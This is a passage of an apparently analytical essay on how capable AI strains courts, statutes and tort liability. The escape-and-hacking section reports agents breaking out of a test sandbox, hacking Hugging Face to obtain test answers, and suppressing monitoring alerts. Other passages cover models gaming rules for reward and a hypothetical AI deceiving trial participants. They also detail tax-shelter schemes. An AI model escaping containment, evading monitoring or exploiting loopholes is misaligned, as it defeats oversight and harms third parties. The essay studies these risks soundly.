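Courts could raise fees to offset cheaper filing, but the present fee has not deterred most of the new plaintiffs. People who cannot afford it can ask the court to waive it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after AI tools became available. Applied to the average number of cases per quarter, those rates imply that about three-quarters of the increase came from people without a waiver. A fee high enough to stop them would also stop people with good claims for small sums, and it would do little to deter anyone who qualified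 for a waiver.

A fee that rose with each additional case a plaintiff filed would be fairer and might deter agents that file in bulk. But it would miss most of the current surge, because about 79 per cent of Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints came from plaintiffs new to the data. An operator with many agents could also avoid the higher fees by spreading its claims over many people or shell companies.

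Sanctions have a similar weakness. Judges can fine people who abuse the courts, but Sauve was living in his car and had little to lose. Schiltz instead ordered staff to shred anything else Sauve sent. This works against one known person but would not work against a stream of new plaintiffs who each file once.

Private arbitration could take some of the load. The parties agree in advance that a private decision-maker will settle their disputes, and they can choose one that works as fast as they want. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, is working on an AI decision-maker that would always have enough time for its cases. Two companies whose AI agents trade with each other thousands of times a day might well prefer this to waiting for a judge. But arbitration requires an agreement, and a factory owner whose building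 is damaged by a fire at a neighbour's chemical depot usually doesn't have one with that neighbour. And if the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask an ordinary court to enforce the award.

### AI triage and AI judges

Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or to a new lower court that would sort cases and handle the simplest ones "mostly with AI". Nearly half of Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, so software that spotted a missing ground for federal jurisdiction on the first day could save a lot of work. But triage leaves the harder cases for people, and if agents multiplied filings tenfold, even a small remainder would overwhelm them. AI judging is the only remedy whose capacity could grow as fast as filings.

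Experiments can now partly show whether AI can judge accurately. For *Judge AI* (2026), the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case closely followed that of a Yugoslav army chief accused of helping Bosnian Serb forces. Versions of the case differed in whether they described the defendant as remorseful or as mocking the tribunal, and in whether the precedent they included supported his conviction or weighed against it.

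When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. In general, the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same test, while the judges largely did the opposite. The full court documents were too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so it worked from its own summaries, and it may have been biased towards upholding convictions.

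The second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman badly hurt in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Wyoming's courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. South Dakota's courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose correctly every time. Of 61 federal judges, 52 per cent chose correctly.

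That 52 per cent is a poor estimate of how often judges get the law wrong, because these judges had 50 minutes and South Dakota's standard arguably left them some discretion. They also seem to have disliked the cap: 31 per cent applied it, when about 46 per cent would have done so if they had all followed the law. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who bends a rule to compensate a disfigured victim may be pursuing justice, and that a model that never does so could be bad for the rule of law even if it is more accurate.

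GPT-5's perfect score came from 200 runs, 25 on each of eight versions of a single case. The score is strong evidence of GPT-5's consistency on that case but much weaker evidence about other cases. An earlier judge had already established the facts. Most trials require someone to decide which witness to believe, and neither experiment tested that.

Other researchers found the models far less dependable. According to Posner and Saran, the law professor Jonathan Choi concluded that off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges because their answers changed with the wording of the question and differed greatly between models. Posner and Saran also report a test in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a set of hypothetical disputes. Some of the models answered the same question inconsistently in up to half the cases, even with their randomness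 setting at zero.

The results differ partly because some of the models tested were older. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used models from 2024, and in Posner and Saran's comparison the only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason step by step. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and labs have since released stronger models. The type of question probably matters too. The car crash case had a right answer, at least by the experiment's design, but a closely balanced dispute may not have one, and human judges also disagree about such disputes. Lawfare contributors who briefed federal judges in the summer of 2026 still said that frontier models produced high-quality legal work "alongside confident and consequential errors".

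None of these tests included a litigant who was trying to fool the judge. Someone with access to the court's model could exploit the sensitivity to phrasing that Choi found by rehearsing a case on it 10,000 times, which no lawyer can do with a human judge, and changing the wording until the model ruled the right way. A court could keep its model secret or use several different ones, but litigants would then find it harder to know how it reached its decisions. Until somebody tests AI judges against determined opponents, their accuracy on honest filings is a poor guide to how they would do in a court full of agents.

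### Rules that keep judging human

Current law in most places would not allow an AI judge. India's Supreme Court has drafted some of the most explicit rules on AI use in the judiciary. The court published them in June 2026 (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*), and they were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran.

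The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would let AI schedule hearings, find defects in new filings, translate documents and do legal research. They would also create a presumption in favour of using it. But they would bar courts from reaching a judgment through AI alone, and bar AI systems from scoring how likely an accused person is to flee or reoffend. No authority could relax these bans. N. V. Anjaria, one of the court's judges, said in September that AI could likewise assist in arbitration but not make the decisions, according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026).

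The American position is less clear. Shah and Levy write that interim guidance from the federal judiciary's governing body prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. In practice, according to Lawfare, judges either avoid frontier models, try them through personal accounts, or use whatever AI comes with their legal research software. One district judge told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI to help with his work on an election case. A federal appeals court responded by quoting a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

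Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, argues that rules like these will limit how far AI transforms the economy as a whole. Laws determine who may practise a profession, who must be present, who makes the final decision and who takes the blame. About a fifth of American jobs require a licence or certificate. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had imagined that justice would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. In response, Rinehart asks what use that would be when a human lawyer has to file the motion.

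This is a good point about companies, which generally cannot appear in an American federal court without a lawyer. It is much weaker for individuals, who can file their own motions. Tens of thousands of them now do so each year, many probably with a chatbot's help. The rules that reserve legal work to people therefore do little to limit the number of cases that individuals bring, but they do stop courts from using AI to decide those cases faster.

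Requiring a human to make the final decision, as India's draft does, seems a sensible compromise if the human has enough time for each case. The United States has just under 700 federal district judgeships. If 700 judges shared 300,000 civil cases and did nothing else, each would have about four hours per case in an 1,800-hour working year. With ten times as many cases, each would have about 25 minutes. A judge might read an AI's draft ruling in that time, but could not also read the evidence and check whether the draft was right.

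## Can statutes withstand machines that search for loopholes?

Even a court with enough time for every case has to apply existing statutes, and people can obey a statute to the letter while defeating its purpose. Legislators describe in advance, in general words, what they want to tax or forbid. A careful reader can often arrange a transaction to fit those words, or to fall just outside them, in ways the legislators didn't foresee. Finding such loopholes has usually taken expensive specialists a long time, and AI could make the search much cheaper.

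Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed a tax shelter from public descriptions of past schemes. A foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. Selling it would produce an $80 loss, which is useless to someone who pays no American tax. The foreigner instead puts the asset into a trust, which takes over the original $100 cost under US tax law. The asset then moves into a subtrust, and an American taxpayer receives a power to take the subtrust's property, which makes him its owner for tax purposes. When the subtrust sells the asset for $20, he reports an $80 loss that he never suffered.

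If he has $80 of other gains, taxed at an assumed 25 per cent, he saves $20. The foreigner still has rights worth $20, so the government has paid for the whole benefit. Both rules in the scheme have sensible purposes, and the loophole appears only when someone combines them. The first rule stops people from wiping out a taxable gain by moving an asset into a trust, and the second stops them from avoiding tax on property they can take whenever they like.

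### Tax law as code

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that AI would find loopholes created by combinations of rules faster than people could deal with them. His *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Schneier compares the tax code to a computer program that takes a year's financial information and produces an amount owed, and tax lawyers search it for flaws as hackers search software. The US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings, and much of the complexity comes from the way different parts interact.

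People can think about only a few of these interactions at once. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which American technology companies used to move profits to tax havens, depended on the laws of three countries. An AI system could search for schemes that depend on the laws of twenty. Schneier expected some to be too complicated for people to understand. He thought an AI system that finds loopholes by accident, while trying to make as much profit as the law allows, was more dangerous than one told to look for them, because people might not notice it happening.

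In 2021 Schneier thought that the ambiguity of legal language would protect most law for some time, because AI needed formal rules and clear feedback. Today's models read ordinary legal text, so this protection is weaker. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and predicts that models will be equally good at finding tax loopholes. Schneier is confident that the big investment banks are already looking for them in secret, but offers no evidence. Feedback on tax schemes is still slower, since a hacker can see at once whether an attack works, while a taxpayer may wait years for a court to decide whether a scheme does.

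### What AI models have found

Blair-Stanek and his colleagues want their project, Shelter Check, to let tax authorities, legislators and courts find tax schemes before tax advisers do, as they explained in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). They built a set of 36 known American schemes, 29 of them from the US Internal Revenue Service's public list of abusive transactions. A specialist spent at least nine hours turning each scheme into legal texts, background facts, goals and concrete steps.

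They then gave two models only the texts, facts and goals, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable scheme in 11 of 36 cases, and Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several parties' money, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains what the other loses.

Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund, and one bet loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund first closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports $90 of the loss. The other parties then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent. Later in the same year the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports only $10 of the gain. The fund breaks even, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to set against other income. Congress had restricted straddles, but closing both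 bets within one year avoids the restriction.

The models were much worse at recognising schemes that could not work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme was bound to fail, then asked the models whether it was at least viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of them and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. So in 2025, anyone using these models to find loopholes still needed a tax lawyer to reject the schemes that would fail.

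In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested for a more disruptive kind of flaw. In software, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker knows about it. Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day as a discovery about existing law that comes from outside the legal system, takes effect without a lawsuit, seriously disrupts government or society, and takes weeks or months to fix. Their main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members discovered that other countries' laws had made them citizens. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government lost its majority until by-elections that December, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because the High Court had to decide several of the cases.

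For the test, lawyers made small changes to real statutes that broke something essential, such as altering a definition so that a ban no longer covered some harmful conduct. Six models then looked for the flaw. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 10 per cent of attempts, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, and the worst found it in under 2 per cent. Sadler and Sherburn expected legal experts to do far better, but did not report giving anyone the same test. They also gave models no credit for finding genuine flaws other than the planted one.

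An experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) produced much higher scores on a different task. Liu, Mou and colleagues took 32 real sets of rules, on matters from airline tickets to drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn higher scores. They showed the model the rules and how a simulation would score the results, but did not tell it to look for loopholes. Its strategies exploited the loopholes that 61 per cent of the removed amendments had closed.

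The model had most of that ability before the training, since the untrained version found 54 per cent with the same number of attempts. Some of the ability may also have been memory, because people have written a great deal about tricks such as booking a flight with a connection and getting off at the stopover. Liu and colleagues also planted loopholes in the rules of invented worlds, where memory is less help. There the trained model found 52 per cent and the untrained one 61. Another AI model ran the simulation and judged the matches, so the scores do not show that a strategy would survive in court.

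Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, and the models in both 2025 studies are several generations old, so all three sets of results probably underestimate what the best models could do by late 2026. Safety training may not help much. Qwen often refused when asked directly for loopholes but almost never refused when asked to get the highest score under the rules.

### How many loopholes stay open

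The average number of open loopholes is the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time it takes to close one. If taxpayers find 10 a year and the government closes each after two years, 20 are open. If AI raises discovery to 100 a year and closing each one still takes two years, 200 are open. To keep the number at 20, the government would have to close each in about ten weeks.

| Loopholes found each year | Average time to close one | Open at any time |
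|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 20 |
| 100 | 2 years | 200 |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 20 |

Governments occasionally work this fast. A US tax law that Trump signed on 22 December 2017 limited a deduction for property taxes from the following year, and some homeowners tried to pay their 2018 taxes early. The IRS announced on 27 December that this would usually not work. But it could do so only because it was interpreting existing law. The same act contained a drafting mistake that gave some bereaved military families surprise tax bills, and Congress took two years to correct it, although nobody defended it. (Schneier, writing in 2021, thought it was still there.)

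When someone profits from a loophole, closing it can take far longer. For decades, fund managers have used the "carried interest" rule to pay a lower rate of tax on much of their income, and lobbyists have defeated several administrations' attempts to end it. The delay also includes any time between taxpayers finding a loophole and the government noticing it. Natarajan (2026), in *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown*, reports that the authorities were preparing to act against a strategy only after the investment firm AQR had made it popular with wealthy clients.

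AI may also slow down the closing of loopholes. The US Treasury usually has to publish a proposed tax regulation, invite public comments and answer the important ones. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Treasury was receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them written by AI. Officials who skip these steps risk losing in court, as the Treasury did in a case involving the telecommunications company Liberty Global.

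### Judging a transaction by its substance

In 2018 Liberty Global exploited a gap between the dates on which two parts of the 2017 tax act took effect, as Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* explains. The company called its plan Project Soy. According to TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026), the first three steps created earnings for US tax purposes without a matching foreign tax bill. The company then claimed a $2.4 billion deduction meant for dividends from foreign subsidiaries. In 2019 the Treasury issued temporary rules to block such transactions, but a court threw them out in 2022 because the Treasury had not invited comments first.

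On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled for the government, by two votes to one, under the much broader economic substance doctrine. Judges developed the doctrine over decades, and Congress put it into the tax code in 2010. It requires that a transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its position, according to PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026).

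The advantage of such a standard is that nobody has to find the loophole in advance. It would probably also defeat o1-preview's trust fund scheme if the taxpayer could show no purpose for it except the tax loss. Other countries have general anti-avoidance rules that work similarly. Britain's, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

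This protection makes the law less certain. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* quotes the Tenth Circuit's holding that the doctrine applies at least when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". But Congress rarely records what it intended for a transaction it never imagined. Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that the US Tax Court had recently required judges to ask separately whether the doctrine is relevant at all. Two companies could therefore do the same thing and face different tests. NTUF's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation*, by a taxpayers' group that filed a brief in the case, argues that judges should use the doctrine only when it is clearly needed. This objection is serious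 under Fuller's principles, which require laws to be clear enough for people to plan around, but it is less persuasive on behalf of a company that admits its steps had no real economic effect.

The doctrine also deters people only if they expect to be caught. Proskauer reports that the court imposed a 40 per cent penalty. A taxpayer who saves $100 through a shelter keeps it if nobody challenges the scheme, and otherwise repays it plus $40. Before fees and interest, the shelter makes money on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 100/140, or about 71 per cent. If AI produces thousands of schemes, each used by a few people, the IRS will struggle to catch that share of users without AI of its own.

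A broad standard does little about loopholes with real economic effects. For example, a company that moves its factory to a country with lower taxes has meaningfully changed its position. A broad standard would also be dangerous in criminal law, where judges could imprison people for conduct that no statute clearly forbade.

### Checking bills and changing law faster

Legislators could use AI to search a bill for loopholes before they vote on it. Schneier points out that opposition parties, journalists and campaigners could do the same and publish what they find. Publishing loopholes is safer before a law takes effect, because nobody can exploit them yet. Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that France's parliament already has an AI model to help with amendments. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a search could find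 a good share of the gaps. In the drug patent rules, their model's first discoveries matched a reform Congress passed in 2003, and later ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision and proposals that Congress has not yet enacted.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose an AI reviewer considers 1,000 possible schemes under a new bill, and ten would work. If it wrongly accepts a third of the others, as o3 did in the Shelter Check test, legislators get 330 false alarms along with the ten real loopholes. One way around this is to translate the law into formal code and have software agents try out sequences of transactions in it, as Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles did in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025). But translating even a few sections takes a lot of expert work, and a mistake could hide a loophole or produce a false one.

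A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so loopholes cannot last forever. But sunset clauses alone would close loopholes far too slowly. If loopholes are found at random times during a law's term, each stays open for half the term on average. To cut that average to ten weeks, legislators would have to rewrite the whole tax code every 20 weeks. Expiry dates also create new gaps of the kind that Liberty Global exploited.

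Delegation is more promising. The legislature sets the purpose and lets an agency change the detailed rules, perhaps through emergency rules that take effect immediately while the public comments. An agency with good AI might change a rule in ten weeks. But it would be making 100 changes a year, and unelected officials would decide what people owe. American courts have also become less willing to leave such decisions to agencies. In 2024 they stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

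### Hyperlaw

Judges change law too, and Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Hyperlaw* that AI could make them do so faster. Thompson starts from the fact that AI makes both contracts and lawsuits cheaper. Cheaper contracts should mean fewer disputes, because the parties can agree in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Cheaper lawsuits have the opposite effect, because parties lose less by leaving gaps in a contract and are less keen to settle when a dispute arises.

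Suppose a buyer claims $10,000 for a faulty van. He thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the seller thinks the buyer's chance is 50 per cent. If a trial costs each of them $3,000, the buyer will accept anything above $4,000 and the seller will pay up to $8,000, so they can settle. If AI reduces the cost to $500 each, the buyer wants at least $6,500 and the seller will pay at most $5,500, so they go to court.

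More trials give judges more chances to revise precedents, the earlier decisions that courts follow. Thompson expects this to speed up legal change most clearly in tort law, which deals with wrongs such as negligent injury, because the people involved usually have no contract. In contract and property law, the two effects could cancel out. Courts took decades to adapt liability rules to railways and might need ten years or less for driverless cars. But investors may hold back if they cannot tell which rules will apply to them.

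Courts that set precedents quickly could close some loopholes without waiting for a legislature. But a new precedent usually applies to what the parties in the case have already done, so frequent changes would leave more people liable under rules they could not have known. Hyperlaw also depends on judges having time to decide the extra cases. Thompson accepts that overloaded courts might raise their fees or restrict who can sue. If they did, or if they let the backlog grow, cheap litigation would produce delays instead of new law.

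### Whether attack or defence gains more

Schneier expects defence to win eventually, because legislators can test new laws for loopholes before passing them, but thinks the transition will be dangerous because so much old law is already in force. The comparison with software makes that transition look shorter than it is. Mozilla wanted to fix all 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and didn't need a vote to do it, but legislators have to vote to close a loophole, and they may hear from lobbyists whose clients earn millions from it.

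It also matters whether loopholes run out, which depends on how often repairs create new ones. If the tax code contains 500 loopholes and no repair opens another, 500 repairs are enough. If every five repairs open one new loophole, the total is 500/(1 − 0.2), or 625. If every five open four, it is 2,500, and if every repair opens another, the repairs never end. When Liu and colleagues ran five of their simulations for 100 rounds, adding an AI-written patch for each successful exploit, the model kept finding new loopholes throughout. Many patches banned particular wording but left the underlying trick available. Better drafters might do better, but the result gives reason to doubt that old laws will soon be free of loopholes.

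AI will probably help people exploit loopholes more than it helps governments close them, for as long as legislatures and courts work at anything like their present speed. It makes loopholes easier for both sides to find, but only governments then need a vote, a regulation or a judgment to act on what they find. Tax authorities are in a better position than most regulators because they can cancel a benefit afterwards. In August 2026, eight years after the transaction in the Liberty Global case, the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the government kept the money. But if an AI developer finds a definition in a safety statute that exempts its newest model, a regulator's win in court eight years later will not undo any harm the model has done.

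## Would liability still deter harm and pay victims?

Gaps in drafting weaken tort law less, because anyone injured by someone else's carelessness can sue under a general duty of care, even if no legislator imagined how the injury would happen. The person responsible pays for the damage, which gives others who run similar risks a reason to be more careful.

To win, a claimant usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. Collecting damages also requires a defendant who can pay. Capable AI agents complicate each of these requirements, as an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

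### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, apparently to find the answers to their test, and got into five customer datasets.

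OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company on 29 September and asked for a court order against further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Alabama's attorney general and Senator Josh Hawley also opened investigations.

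The historian Jill Lepore asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI was above the law. Neely (2026), in *The Perp Walk*, agrees with Lepore that companies' private safety promises cannot replace public law, but objects to calling AI agents "outlaws", because people and companies built them and gave them access. Neely also points out that telling an injured party "the company is responsible" doesn't help them much, since civil claims, criminal charges and directors' duties each require different proof.

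### What a claimant would have to prove

OpenAI had no contract with Hugging Face, but people can owe a duty of care to strangers whom they foreseeably endanger. Foreseeability is probably the easiest part of this case. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in July that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and called it an open secret (Toner 2026). California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The type of loss is a bigger obstacle to liability. American courts are reluctant to make careless defendants pay strangers for purely financial losses, and agents that exist only as software will often cause such losses.

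To prove a breach of duty, a plaintiff must show that the company was careless, not just that its agent did something harmful. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. If better isolation would have cost $2 million and removed a 1 per cent chance of $500 million in damage, it would have prevented $5 million in expected harm, so leaving it out was negligent by this test. With AI agents, nobody knows that probability, and the company holds the best evidence. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports.

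OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Even if true, that isn't a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

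More troublingly, agents may become able to escape even from careful developers. Negligence law would then leave victims with nothing. Strict liability would compensate them, because it makes defendants pay however careful they were, and product liability is partly strict. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. When a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot was a service rather than a product, and that its words were protected speech. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025, according to Stanger and Schneier's *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026). But product liability covers people injured by a product that has been supplied, and OpenAI had not supplied the Hugging Face agents to anyone.

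Hacking laws raise a different difficulty because they usually require knowledge or intent. LASST relies on a California computer crime statute that applies to a person who accesses a system "knowingly and without permission". Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawyers and legislators disagree about whether the federal equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can be applied to AI companies at all. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the agents cannot be defendants without legal personhood and that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. But it also argues that it would be absurd to conclude that no crime had taken place if someone told a bot to make as much money as possible and it robbed a bank.

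*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whoever deploys an AI system as having done whatever the system did. Where a law requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI system had that intent. The proposal puts responsibility on the party best able to prevent harm, but judges have no settled way to decide what an AI system intended.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's civil code has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Claimants must still prove their case. In its suit against OpenAI, LASST has to show knowledge and explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else's computers, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

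Causation could become easier to prove in some cases, because software can record every action, while human witnesses forget. But the defendant usually keeps the records. Jordi Weinstock, who works on AI and law at Harvard, describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others, making it hard to reconstruct afterwards who decided what (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). The agents might also interfere with the records. Bonta's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

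Even with perfect records, a court has to decide which of several parties is responsible. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, an American appeals court treated the customer, rather than Perplexity, as the one who had accessed Amazon's site. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one computer-access claim, but it means that a victim who sues the richest company involved may have sued the wrong party.

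Hugging Face's compensation would probably be modest, because courts award damages only for harm that happened. California avoids this limit by suing over misleading business practices and a public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state can seek penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, two defendants would owe about $400,000. Counting every misleading message to the public would produce a far larger penalty. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh when violations were counted in a similar way. An order changing how OpenAI tests models could matter more to the company than either penalty.

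### What European and American statutes provide

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

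The EU revised its product liability directive, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and make the manufacturer pay for harm from defects whether or not it was careless. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume the defect or the causal link. This is a substantial improvement for people injured by medical AI systems. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive.

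The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI, so claimants rely mostly on state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for fines, which don't compensate victims. Kolt notes that both laws refer to models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That wording allows legislators to regulate such conduct without deciding whether an AI system can commit a crime.

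### When the defendant cannot pay

Liability deters a company to the extent that the company expects to pay. A court cannot collect more than the defendant owns, so the expected payment is

*p* × min(*D*, *A*)

where *p* is the chance that a court holds the company liable, *D* is the damages and *A* is the company's assets.

Suppose a company's project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a court would certainly hold the company liable. The expected harm is $100 million. If the company has only $500 million, it expects to pay at most 1 per cent of that, or $5 million. A $20 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but a company that cared only about money would not buy it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected payment would fall to at most $2.5 million.

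| Chance of harm | Damages | Company's assets | Expected harm | Most the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $131 billion | $100 billion | $1.31 billion |
| 1% | So large that no court survives | Any amount | Larger still | Nothing |

Whether a company is judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the harm. A developer with the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 could pay for a $10 billion accident, so the threat of a lawsuit should make it careful to avoid one. But liability alone gives the same developer very little reason to take more care over a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. Companies can also deliberately make this problem worse by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets,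 because shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

In the last row, *p* is zero because the company would pay no damages after a disaster that killed the claimants, destroyed the courts or left the company too powerful for any court to enforce a judgment against it. Liability therefore gives its executives no additional reason to avoid such a disaster, though they have other reasons, including their own survival.

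### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that if nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should impose them earlier, when a smaller accident shows that the company was running the risk. In his example, an AI system cannot honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces them. The injured participants could sue for ordinary damages, and the court would add punitive damages for the much worse harm that a system that would do this might have caused.

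Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a warning accident that causes $50 million of damage. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive award after a warning accident would have to be $100 million divided by 1/100, or $10 billion. Weil would reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely, since punishing unrelated accidents wouldn't reduce that risk.

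A developer with $500 million could not pay $10 billion in damages, so Weil would require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that estimated a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $10 billion would charge at least $100 million, which the developer would pay before anything went wrong. The insurer would also have good reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less if they were better. Weil also wants courts to treat the development of dangerous AI as they treat blasting with explosives, an abnormally dangerous activity for which people are liable even if they took care.

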